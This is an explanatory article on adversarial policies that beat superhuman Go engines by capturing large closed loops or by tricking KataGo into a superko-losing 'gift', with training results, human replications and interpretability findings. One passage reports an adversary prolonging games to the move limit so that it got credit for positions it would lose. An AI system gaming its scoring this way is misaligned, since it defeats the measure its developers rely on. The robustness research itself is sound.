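After the passing attack, Tony Wang wrote that the team was working on attacks that would win with "no weird rule technicalities". Wang and colleagues then used the same method to train a new adversary against versions of KataGo that could not pass early. It learned to surround and capture one very large group, usually one that formed a closed loop. This is an ordinary capture, in which the stones run out of liberties and are removed from the board whatever the scoring rule.

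### The parts of the trap

A simplified position at the bottom edge of a larger board shows how the attack works. White is the adversary and Black is KataGo:

```
7   W  W  W  W  W  W  W
6   W  B  B  B  B  B  W
5   W  B  W  W  W  B  W
4   W  B  W  .  W  B  W
3   W  B  W  W  .  B  W
2   W  B  B  B  B  B  W
1   W  W  W  .  .  W  W
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The seven white stones in the middle are the bait. Sixteen black stones form a loop around them, and more white stones, assumed to be safe, surround the loop. Black's group has three liberties, at d1, e1 and e3.

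If it is Black's turn, Black plays e3 and puts the bait in atari. White cannot rescue it, so Black captures it at d4 and lives. If it is White's turn, White plays d1, and if Black then plays e3, White captures the whole loop at e1. A human player who counts the liberties can see that Black has to act at once. In larger positions of this kind, KataGo often plays elsewhere.

### A game from start to finish

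*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, goes through a typical game. The adversary played White with 600 visits per move, and the defended Latest played Black with 1,600. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a 6-dan amateur, wrote the commentary.

The adversary played poorly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. Pelrine agreed that a strong human player would have had a large advantage in KataGo's position. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small "square four" group as bait in one quarter of the board. Players normally consider this shape dead. Elsewhere the adversary played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspected that this helped the adversary later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it could ignore several moves there.

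At move 74 the adversary started using the apparently dead stones to set up an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, which by then formed a loop around the bait. KataGo could have saved the loop at any time before move 189 and still won by a huge margin. According to Pelrine, the saving moves were trivial for anyone of KataGo's usual strength, and even someone who had played for only a few months might have found them. KataGo missed them, and after the adversary's move 189 the loop could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

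In most of the games Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture and sometimes after swinging back and forth. In another game, the undefended Latest, searching 4,096 visits per move, estimated its chance of winning at 91% at move 248, less than 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. The estimate fell below 1% at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and fell again at move 272, and the adversary captured the group on the next move. A sound evaluation seems unlikely to change so completely five times in 24 moves, even though the players were fighting a ko and the group's safety may have depended on exchanges elsewhere. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

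### How the adversary found the loop

Wang and colleagues gave the adversary no information about loops and didn't know of this weakness until after the training. The adversary started with random weights and trained first against checkpoint 39, a very early and small KataGo network, then against ten later networks up to Latest, all playing without search. Wang and colleagues then raised Latest's search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072. The passing adversary had never trained against a victim that searched, so the two attacks differ in their training as well as in the weakness they exploit.

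Pelrine looked at sample games taken at intervals of about a tenth of the training. Early on, the adversary often beat checkpoint 39, but he could not find a consistent plan in its play. KataGo's early networks seemed to misjudge liberties in many kinds of position when they played without search, and the adversary exploited whatever mistake came up.

By about 220 million training steps, the adversary had developed a pattern of giving up most of the board and luring the victim into building one large group with few liberties. It left many kos and single stones in atari around that group. The victim's final mistake was often to fill one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, which let the adversary capture everything. Some of these groups formed loops, but more did not.

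This version regularly beat Latest when Latest played without search, but almost never when Latest used 4,096 visits. Latest could usually save the important stones until just before the capture, so even a short search had a good chance of finding the danger.

Meanwhile the adversary's results against the weak checkpoint 39 got worse. Pelrine doubted that the old network was any better at detecting the trap. Checkpoint 39 played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, including captures of the loose stones in atari, and some of those moves happened to save the large group. Human beginners do something similar when they can't tell whether a defence is necessary.

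From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mostly on loops, but until nearly 500 million steps it still struggled against victims that used search. Pelrine attributes this to the traps being too short. Successful attacks on Latest with 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between the victim's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself, and many of the early loops left fewer. Towards the end of training, the adversary produced longer traps and began to win consistently.

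A comparison of two sets of 25 wins supports this explanation. The gap between the last chance and the capture averaged 6.4 moves in wins by an older adversary, which had trained against victims with at most 256 visits. It averaged 8.4 moves in wins by the final adversary against a victim with ten million visits. The final adversary had partly offset the deeper search by making the decisive mistake occur more moves before the capture.

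### Results at different levels of search

Wang and colleagues tested the final adversary with 600 visits per move on the full board:

| Version of Latest | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Undefended | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
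| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The ban on early passes had created a weakness in seki, but that weakness does not explain the cyclic adversary's wins, because the adversary did just as well against the undefended engine, which had no such ban. The team also checked that the adversary was not winning those games with the old passing trick.

More search helped KataGo. The adversary's win rates at the two highest settings, 82% and 72%, are clearly below 97.3%, though the difference between them could be chance, since each setting had only 50 games. But ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on expensive consumer hardware. Facebook's ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as much search when it played professionals. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't improve its results and may have made them worse.

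The adversary also reached winning positions more often than its win rates show. Of the nine games it lost to KataGo at a million visits, Pelrine found five in which it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. KataGo was therefore in a lost position at some point in at least 46 of the 50 games. The adversary's search still assumed that KataGo would play straight from its policy, without searching, so the adversary sometimes delayed a capture because it predicted that KataGo would not defend. It found the right move in all five positions once its search simulated KataGo's own search, though the simulation needed between 10 and 100,000 visits, depending on the position.

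Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost to the defended engine at 1,600 visits. In every one, the adversary had built a loop or come within one stone of it. In four, it missed a clear chance to capture. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but mostly with moves that a player might make anyway to finish a game that was going well, so they are weak evidence that KataGo had noticed the threat.

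The attack usually wins or loses by a large margin. The sample games on *Cyclic attack*, another page of the website, include eight wins for the adversary against the defended engine with 4,096 visits, seven of them by more than 100 points. The two sample losses were by 155.5 and 231.5 points, because an adversary that has given up most of the board has little left if it fails to capture the loop.

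### The cost of training and the size of the board

The training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the estimated minimum for training Latest, compared with 0.13% for the passing adversary. But much of the computation went to the victim's search in the last stages, and the adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of the number in Latest's training. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of Latest's computation, already won 94% of its games against the defended engine at 4,096 visits.

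This is a large budget for an attack, but it did not make the adversary a good Go player. Wang and colleagues put it on the KGS Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a novice. According to FAR AI, Tony Wang, himself a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. These margins are far smaller than his wins of more than 250 points against the passing adversary, so the new program played somewhat more normal Go. As before, its search modeled its human opponents as if they were Latest.

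The attack also needs room. Against Latest with 8,192 visits, the adversary never won on a board smaller than 12 by 12, and it didn't build loops there either. The passing attack worked on boards as small as 7 by 7. A small loop like the one in the diagram would fit on a 9 by 9 board, but the adversary also needs space to get the victim to close the loop and then surround it without the victim detecting the threat. Too little training on small boards may have contributed, since only 11% of the adversary's training games were on boards of 11 by 11 or smaller.

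### Other engines

Wang and colleagues next tested the adversary, without retraining, against two engines it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF 80,000. With these settings, both engines won most of their games against Latest with 128 visits, the level at which the team estimates Latest becomes superhuman.

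These rates are low, but a 17-kyu player should never win such a game. In a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang calculated that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3245, enough for the world's top 250. The adversary also won with the same kind of attack. In both sample wins against Leela Zero on the project's *Transfer* page, the final margin equals all 361 points on the board, adjusted for komi, so Leela Zero finished with no points on the board.

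The low rates don't show that the other engines were much safer than KataGo, because the adversary's search predicted KataGo's moves while its opponents played different ones. Wu thought that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would probably win consistently too. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* who had watched people use the attack suggested another reason for the low rates. Once human players reach a winning position, they almost always close off the opponent's chances to recover, but the adversary leaves some open. An engine it wasn't trained against may take one of these chances by accident, without having detected any danger.

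### People learn the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's games, then used its strategy himself with no computer help during play. His opponents included JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. It ranked 9 dan on KGS and was the strongest bot available there at the time. He beat it in 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the loop as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

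He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. In the game he won against KataGo, the engine used a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament, which FAR AI expected to be at least as strong as Latest.

These games are better evidence against the scoring objection than any match between programs. Pelrine played JBXKata005 under the normal conditions of a server for human players. In the published examples against JBXKata005 and the two engines at 100,000 visits, the engine resigned after it lost the looped group or could no longer save it.

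His method had four parts:

1. Place a small group where the engine will want to surround it.
2. Surround the engine's surrounding stones, loosely at first.
3. Make the capture certain before the engine starts to defend.
4. Meanwhile, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

The attack can work even when some of the engine's moves are good. In the game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had arranged the stones by move 95 so that KataGo's best move was the one that completed the loop. He had surrounded the loop by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. According to the forum post, an attacker should start the race to capture even if counting liberties suggests they will lose it, because the engine will often play elsewhere instead of fighting back.

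Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it handicaps of three, five and then nine extra stones, placed on the board before his first move. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with a nine-stone handicap would have a virtually 100% chance of beating any opponent. The bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's bait from the start, which made the bait slightly harder to set up, and his encirclement still had many gaps at move 141. The bot could easily have lived or captured important stones, but it did neither and resigned after losing the group.

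Other players then repeated the attack by hand against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, the open-source engine Sai, and FineArt, a strong Chinese engine. But according to the forum post, most of its readers probably couldn't do it, because the attacker has to win a long fight while keeping the rest of the board under control. In March 2024, FAR AI recorded another win by Pelrine, against a KataGo network that had by then trained on such positions but was playing without search.

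### Were the engines ever superhuman?

The forum post's title reflects its author's view that if strong human players can beat the best engines, those engines are probably not superhuman, even though an engine beat Lee Sedol. The author first described Go as no longer "solved" but changed the wording after readers objected. A game is solved when its result under perfect play is known, and Go on a full-size board has never been solved.

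One of those readers also called the original framing misleading, because people had not discovered the weakness by playing but were carrying out a strategy that a KataGo-style training program had found using a large amount of computation. The author replied that players of chess and Go have always prepared with outside help. If a computer finds a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's favourite chess openings and a player uses it to beat him, the player has still won. The critic answered that querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times would be a borderline case. The author responded that nobody can memorise millions of games, so the player has to learn a general idea from them and apply it to new positions, which is what skill at the game consists of.

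The author has the stronger argument about Pelrine's games. Pelrine had no help during play and beat Leela Zero, which the adversary had never trained against. He also had to adapt the plan to a nine-stone handicap, which the adversary's games could not have prepared him for.

The word "superhuman" can still be accurate after the attack, because Wang and colleagues use it for an engine's estimated rating. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and through a chain of results between programs, Wang's team estimated that Latest with 512 visits would rate about 4500, more than 600 points above the best human. Such ratings predict results among players who try to play good Go in the usual way, but they fail for an adversary that beats KataGo and loses to novices.

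One reader described the engine that Pelrine beat as strongly superhuman unless its opponent knows its weakness. That description fits the results better than either the post's title or the ratings alone. People, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this flaw before. Without exploiting it, a 6-dan amateur would expect to lose an even game to a 9-dan bot, let alone a game in which the bot started with nine extra stones.

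## Why engines misjudge these groups

David Wu thinks KataGo overrates loops because its network counts their liberties more than once. This explanation fits much of the evidence, though nobody has yet found such a count inside the network.

### Counting the same liberties again

Wu explained his idea in comments on the 2023 forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer updates a point on the board mainly from that point and its immediate neighbours. Detailed information about a stone ten points away therefore takes about ten layers to arrive. Wu compared this to the game of telephone, in which people pass a whispered message along a line.

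Such a network could count liberties by passing running totals along the stones of a group. For example, a stone that receives a total of three from the east and has one liberty of its own would pass a total of four to the west. Another total travels east in the same way. If the group is a line, or branches like a tree, the totals stop at the ends and each stone gets the right number. A closed loop has no ends, so the totals keep going round and add the same liberties again.

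Here is an invented example at the bottom edge of a larger board, where the outer white stones are safe:

```
7   W  W  W  W  W  W  W  W
6   W  B  B  B  B  B  B  W
5   W  B  W  W  W  W  B  W
4   W  B  W  .  .  W  B  W
3   W  B  W  W  W  W  B  W
2   W  B  B  B  B  B  B  W
1   W  W  W  .  .  W  W  W
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

Black's loop has two liberties, d1 and e1. The white stones inside it also have two, d4 and e4. Whoever moves first wins the race to capture.

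The totals move one stone per step. After 10 steps, both liberties have reached the black stone at d6 from both directions, so the count there is 4. After 28 steps, the totals have gone round again and the count is 8. If we replace the black stone at b6 with a white one, the other 17 black stones still form one group with the same two liberties, but the group is now a chain with two ends, so the count at d6 stays at 2.

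| Steps | Closed loop | Chain, with White at b6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 28 | 8 | 2 |
| True number of liberties | 2 | 2 |

An engine that counted eight liberties for the loop and two for the stones inside would rate the race as an easy win. It might then play elsewhere, and White would capture the loop. The white stones inside also form a ring, but Wu expects engines to handle small rings correctly, because a few network layers are enough to cover the whole shape and rings around eyes are extremely common in the training games.

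The correct method is to count each empty point next to the group once, which requires keeping track of the points already counted. Wu notes that programmers often forget to do this when they write code that follows connections from point to point, so their code works on trees but fails on loops. He suspects that training led the network to the simpler rule because that rule works in more than 99.9% of games.

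The post's author doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported his view, since KataGo solves those problems when there is no large loop and fails when there is one. He had also edited many of the misjudged positions and found that breaking the loop removed the error even if the inner group remained surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the loop's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group.

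KataGo's input is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. The input already marks groups with up to three liberties, so in the invented example the network would receive the correct number before its layers did any counting. An inflated liberty count therefore can't easily explain why KataGo often stayed confident until one move before the capture. Counting the same eye twice might explain it, because a group with two eyes is alive even if it has no other liberties.

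### Changing a stone or two

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the loop with pairs of nearly identical boards. In a pair they built by hand, swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones closes or breaks the loop but does not change the score, the liberty counts, the best next moves or whether any group lives or dies. A second pair comes from a game a team member played against KataGo. Its two boards differ by one stone, which changes the score by at most one point.

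In both pairs the group is dead whether or not the loop is closed, yet many KataGo networks evaluate the two boards in a pair very differently. The two boards are about equally unusual, so the rarity of the whole position alone would not explain the gap. Together with Wu's edits, the pairs are good evidence that the closed loop itself causes the error, whatever calculation produces it.

### The channels at layer 26

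The team then looked inside Latest, the network that the adversaries attacked, to see where it processed the two boards differently. Each layer produces 256 channels, and each channel holds one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. All the comparisons used the network without search.

For the pair from the real game, the two boards produced fairly similar activations at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in the hand-built pair. They also stood out when Wang and colleagues kept the board fixed and compared Latest with a later KataGo network that had trained on loop positions.

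The team used two more pairs of boards as checks. In one pair, the loop was alive on both boards, and the channels still differed, but more faintly. In the other, the loop was already broken and the team moved a stone that didn't affect it. Those channels then showed nothing unusual.

Further training of any kind could have caused the difference between the two networks, so the team compared nine networks separated by roughly equal amounts of training, with Latest in the middle. Only the last two had trained on loops, and they differed from Latest far more than the other six did. Ordinary training is therefore an unlikely cause, though two networks are a small sample.

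The network therefore responds internally to a closed loop, and training on loops changes that response. But the study doesn't establish that the response is a liberty count. A running total passed from stone to stone should appear mainly on the stones of the loop, whereas these channels changed across the whole board. They may instead encode a general judgement, such as who is winning. That judgement would differ between the boards, and between the networks, however the original mistake arose. This would also explain why the difference was fainter when the loop was alive, because rating the loop as safe is then correct.

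Wang and colleagues caution that layer 26 may not be the root cause, because the retrained networks already begin to diverge sharply around layer 21. A stronger test would be to alter the channels directly and see whether KataGo then judges the loop correctly. The team suggests this as a possibility but doesn't report trying it. Finding a running total in the earlier layers would support Wu's account more directly.

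Wu also checked test positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent version of AlphaZero, and all three badly misjudged the loops. These engines all use a convolutional network and train by self-play, so either could be the cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) attributes the errors to a poor understanding of information from across the board. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that an engine with a transformer, a network that can connect distant parts of the board directly, also lost to attacks on loops. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause, although a transformer might learn its own faulty way of counting.

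### Searching for the saving move

KataGo loses fewer games to the adversary when it searches more. The extra search may help it judge loops, but it may also lead it to build fewer of them or make it harder for the adversary to predict. Match results alone can't separate these effects, so Wang and colleagues tested single positions.

The team's Go expert chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each was KataGo's last chance to win, and each had fairly clear right and wrong moves. The team then increased the search and recorded which move KataGo ranked first:

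| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move, usually a strong threat that the opponent has to answer, only postponed the decision. The team also tested six positions in which the capture was three moves away. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found the right move in five. In the sixth, it failed with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million.

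The positions above came from games against an older adversary, which set shorter traps than the final one. The team also took five positions from randomly chosen games in which the final adversary had beaten KataGo at a million visits. They gave KataGo a billion visits to choose one move in each position, around a hundred times as much search as programs typically use in tournaments against one another. It chose a losing move in all five. The sample is small and contains only games KataGo lost, but KataGo lost most of its games at a million visits, so these losses were not rare.

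Search fails here because the same network that misjudges the loop also guides the search. If Black needs to save a loop that the network rates as safe, the saving move looks like a wasted turn, so the policy gives it a low probability. The network also estimates about a 99% chance of winning after moves elsewhere, so the search keeps exploring those moves instead.

The search also uses this network to predict White's replies. If the loop looks safe, attacking it looks pointless, so White's best moves also get few visits. If White needs four moves to complete the capture and each gets 1% of the visits at its turn, only one simulation in 100 million would follow the whole attack. Most of the others would stop earlier and add another estimate of 99% to the average.

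A real search does better than this invented calculation because it shifts visits towards White's attack once the attack starts to look promising. But a few simulations first have to go deep enough to reveal the danger, and that takes more depth than in the passing attack, where the loss was only two moves away. Until then, the search relies on the network's mistaken estimate.

### A board that KataGo loses to itself

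Engines can also misjudge long sequences that don't involve an attack on a loop. Wang and colleagues constructed a board by hand where Black has several separate columns of stones and White has a large group on the right. Black moves first and can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two unconnected columns, Black immediately connects them. Otherwise, Black connects any two that are still separate. Once all the columns are connected, they surround the white group and Black can capture it.

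Yet when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. The team attributes this to Black having to follow the rule for many moves without a mistake. If Black fails to answer once, White can fill both spaces between two columns and separate them permanently. If Black had to give 20 correct replies and got each one wrong 2.5% of the time, Black would lose about 40% of the games.

The number of replies is only an example, but it shows that this result doesn't depend on one severe misjudgement like the one with loops. The board is also very unlike one from a real game, and an opponent could not normally steer KataGo into it. The result is evidence that KataGo can play unfamiliar positions badly, but we can learn little from it about how KataGo counts liberties.

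### Rare positions and a faulty rule

Wu's explanation combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that large loops were rare in training, and that the network learned a rule that fails on them.

In his comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that large loops that are not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. He did not count loops in KataGo's training games. At a rate of 0.1%, the 57 million games in Latest's training would include 57,000 with such loops, so the network may have trained on thousands of them. But the simple rule worked in nearly all the other games, so there was little to gain from learning a more complicated one.

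KataGo consistently overrates the safety of the loop, and breaking the loop often removes the error. Rarity alone would explain mistakes, but not necessarily the same mistake each time, so a faulty general rule is more likely than a collection of unrelated mistakes. The rule could involve liberties, eyes or some other sign of safety. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data were the main reasons, even if he had the details wrong, but acknowledged that he had no direct confirmation.

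If KataGo misjudges these groups only because it lacked practice, training on varied loops should also improve its play on new ones. But if it keeps the faulty rule and learns exceptions for the loops it has seen, a new adversary could still win with a loop of a different size or shape.

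## Adding the missing positions to training, December 2022 to May 2024

David Wu addressed KataGo's weakness with loops the same way he had addressed its trouble in difficult openings, by starting some training games from positions it rarely reached on its own. Even professional games contained too few examples of loops. Writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu explained that the adversary could generate as many as he needed.

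### The hand-picked positions

From mid-December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began in positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. Wu chose the positions from the adversary's training and test games. According to Wang and colleagues, he also spent several hours adding versions by hand in which the same group had a different number of liberties or "false" eyes.

A false eye is an empty point that a group surrounds but will eventually have to fill, because the opponent can otherwise cut off and capture some of the surrounding stones. If the group forms a loop, those stones are also connected around the other side of the loop, so the opponent may be unable to cut them off. A loop with two such eyes can therefore be alive.

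The contrasting versions encouraged the network to evaluate each loop separately. If it had trained only on loops that die, it could have learned another faulty rule, that every loop is dead.

About two months later, in his comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported that the network's predictions for many of these positions had changed dramatically. The predictions were still improving with each new network, though some kinds of loop seemed harder to learn. The share of games starting from loops grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other arrangements that KataGo misjudged. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from custom positions of all kinds, so loops were still a small part of these.

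### Three rounds of attack

The last network before the change lost all 50 of its test games against the original cyclic adversary, even with 200 visits per move. The May 2023 network lost none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. Without search, it still lost 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%), so it had not learned to judge every loop correctly. With only 32 visits, it won all 50 games.

This defence took little computation. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training run used about 2,800 V100 days between those two networks. If between 0.08% and 0.3% of that went into games that started from loops, the repair took about two to eight V100 days, plus Wu's own time. However, Wu could choose the positions only because an adversary that had taken 2,223 V100 days of computation had already found them.

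Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training, this time against KataGo networks that had been trained on loops. After another 1,155 V100 days, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. The team stopped because of a conference deadline. From the training curve, they guessed that a win rate of 90% at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 V100 days. They thought that if KataGo received much more training on loops, attacking it might require too much compute.

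The next two rounds did not support this. By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much training with loops as the May network. Tseng and colleagues gave the retrained adversary another 1,098 V100 days of training, replacing its opponent over several months as new KataGo networks came out. The resulting "continuous adversary" won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

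In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this adversary's games to the training, and its win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had. It won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then resumed training the adversary from the first round, this time against the May 2024 network. After only 293 V100 GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 1,024. It was still improving when they stopped. They called it the big adversary because of the size of its loops.

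| KataGo network | Cyclic adversary | Further training (V100 days) | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (Latest) | Original | – | 97.3% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | First retrained | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Continuous | None | 3% | – |
| May 2024 | Big | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

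The training on loops had a lasting benefit. The original adversary still won most of its games when Latest searched ten million positions per move, whereas the May 2024 network, searching only 65,536 positions per move, won 44% of its games against the best adversary trained to beat it. But the compute needed to train a new attack did not rise from round to round. The last attack may have needed little compute partly by luck, since the runs differed in their starting points and in the opponents they practised against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the continuous adversary trained slowly because it faced a long series of opponents and happened to settle on a narrow kind of loop that was hard to improve.

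The May 2024 network was probably no easier to attack than the December one. The big adversary also beat the December network, which it had not trained against, in 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The continuous adversary, which had trained against the December network, won less often, so that network already had a weakness that the continuous adversary did not exploit.

### What changed on the board

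All these adversaries won by capturing a loop. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's website, the first retrained adversary moved the loop from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. As it adapted to its new target, it lost some of its strength against KataGo's older networks. Its win rate against Latest at 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to about 56%.

The continuous adversary's distinguishing feature was its bait, a group it built inside the loop in almost the same way every time, with a characteristic pattern of cutting stones. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the site, describes a game in which the adversary beat the December network at 65,536 visits. KataGo had loosely surrounded the bait by move 98, and the adversary completed its pattern at move 122. KataGo could still have saved the loop at move 210, but it lost the whole group on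 move 217 and the game by 128.5 points.

The big adversary tended to create long, wide loops. In a game against the May 2024 network, also at 65,536 visits, it at first left the area open towards the centre and placed stones around it for more than fifty moves before seriously trying to encircle it. It connected some of its surrounding stones, which gave them more liberties, so KataGo had to detect the danger earlier. KataGo closed the loop itself on move 198. By then the loop could not be saved, and the adversary captured it on move 233.

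A person playing against these attacks would hardly need to distinguish between them, because the defence is the same: capture the bait before the opponent captures the loop. The bait has few liberties and cannot escape, and its shape and location barely affect how hard this is.

Tseng and colleagues use this comparison to define human robustness. In their thought experiment, an observer who knows how the game will go asks a person of ordinary skill to take over at a chosen moment, without telling them what will happen. If that person would consistently and deliberately turn the loss into a win, the engine is not human-robust. Being asked is itself a hint that something important is happening, so the test slightly favours the person. Even so, the researchers believe that an amateur would defend correctly against these attacks virtually every time. They base this on their analysis of the positions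 and don't report a trial with amateurs.

Carrying out the attacks is harder than stopping them, and the differences between them do matter to a person attempting them. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the continuous adversary's method. He succeeded when he gave his decisive threat a second purpose. At move 277 he threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to the loop and also removed liberties from the loop. KataGo let him capture the string. It could still have saved the loop and stayed well ahead, but it played elsewhere. The network chose the same losing move when given 4,096 visits.

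Pelrine beat that network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, using the big adversary's method. He deliberately gave the groups around the loop many liberties. KataGo's last chance was at move 232, when it could have forced a seki between the loop and one of the surrounding groups, which would have given it time to capture another.

These results suggest that KataGo learned about the loops in its training without learning a rule that works for loops in general. A network that counted each liberty once should handle a loop equally well in the corner or at the side, and whether it surrounds six points or twenty. KataGo's developers kept adding positions, and the May 2024 network still beat the continuous adversary after three months of training on its games, but the attackers found kinds of loop that the collection did not yet contain. One reader of the 2023 forum post had predicted something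 similar, with the attacker moving to another corner once the network learned to defend the first. The reader also expected the network to forget the first corner as it learned to defend the second, which did not happen.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found a second weakness in the December 2023 network, unrelated to loops. They trained a new adversary from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet specialised in loops, hoping it would explore more widely. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing.

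An invented example in the corner of a larger board shows the trick. KataGo is Black, it is Black's turn, and the outer black stones are safe:

```
4   B  B  B  B  B  B
3   .  B  B  B  B  B
2   W  W  W  W  B  B
1   .  W  .  B  .  B
    a  b  c  d  e  f
```

White's group has one eye at a1. It needs another at c1, but the black stone at d1 prevents this. If White plays c1, Black connects at e1 and White still has only one eye. The group is dead, and Black has no need to play here at all. The attack works if Black plays c1 anyway:

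1. Black's stones at c1 and d1 now have a single liberty, e1.
2. White plays e1 and captures both.
3. White's stone at e1 has only one liberty, d1, so Black would like to capture it by playing there. That would leave one black stone at d1 with c1 and e1 empty, exactly as in the diagram. Positional superko, which forbids repeating an earlier position of the whole board, rules it out.
4. Black has to play elsewhere. White plays d1, which makes c1 a real eye, and the dead group is alive.

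Go players call this exchange sending two and returning one. Because the repetition would come after three turns, both situational superko and the basic ko rule would allow Black to recapture. Under positional superko, Black can still escape by first making a threat that White has to answer, because the extra stones change the board and make d1 legal.

The attack usually takes hundreds of moves to prepare. By move 24 of one sample game against the December network at 512 visits, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. The adversary later placed stones in KataGo's territory, where they should have died. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206 and repeated this several times without harm, because the group next to them had no other eye. At move 263 the adversary made that eye. KataGo offered two more stones at move 344, the adversary captured them, and superko prevented KataGo from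 taking one back. Two moves after the capture, the adversary secured the group's second eye. KataGo still appeared to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

The adversary won 91% of its games at this setting. Its training had used about 6% as much computation as KataGo's, and part of that went into exploiting the scoring in a different way. When a training game reached the 900-move limit, the program scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games to the limit with long ko fights, and the researchers worried that it was getting credit for positions it would lose if play continued. They first counted such games as losses, and then as worse than any normal loss. The share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22% and then to zero.

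### Having a rule and using it

The gift cannot be excused as something people would accept, as the pass in the first attack could. KataGo had trained under superko, and its input marks the moves that superko forbids. Even without that rule, the gift would have gained Black nothing. If Black could recapture at d1, the board would look the same as before the gift but with White to play, as though Black had passed.

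The superko rule explains why KataGo's gift was a disaster, but not why KataGo offered it. One possible reason is that few points remain late in a game, so a wasted turn loses almost nothing, and little discourages the network from playing a pointless move that looks harmless.

KataGo's superko input marks the forbidden move too late to help the network reject the gift. Before the gift, Black's own stone is on d1, so there is no forbidden move to mark there. The mark appears only after White has captured the two stones. To reject the gift without searching, the network would have to recognise from the arrangement of the stones that superko will forbid the recapture two turns later. It can learn this only from games in which the ban made a difference, and those were probably rare. An engine can therefore always obey a rule when choosing a move but still fail to account for it when evaluating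 a position.

As with the early pass, training on many rule sets may have made this harder. Some of KataGo's games used the basic ko rule or situational superko, where the same gift only wastes a turn. The network would have needed enough examples to learn that the ko setting can decide whether a dead group comes back to life. Tseng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a simple way to do so would be to compare the probability of the gift under each ko rule.

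Search can make up for what the network lacks, because the program applies the rules exactly to the moves it examines. The danger from the gift adversary is also only a few moves ahead, unlike in the attack on loops. Accordingly, the gift adversary's win rate fell sharply once KataGo used more than 1,024 visits.

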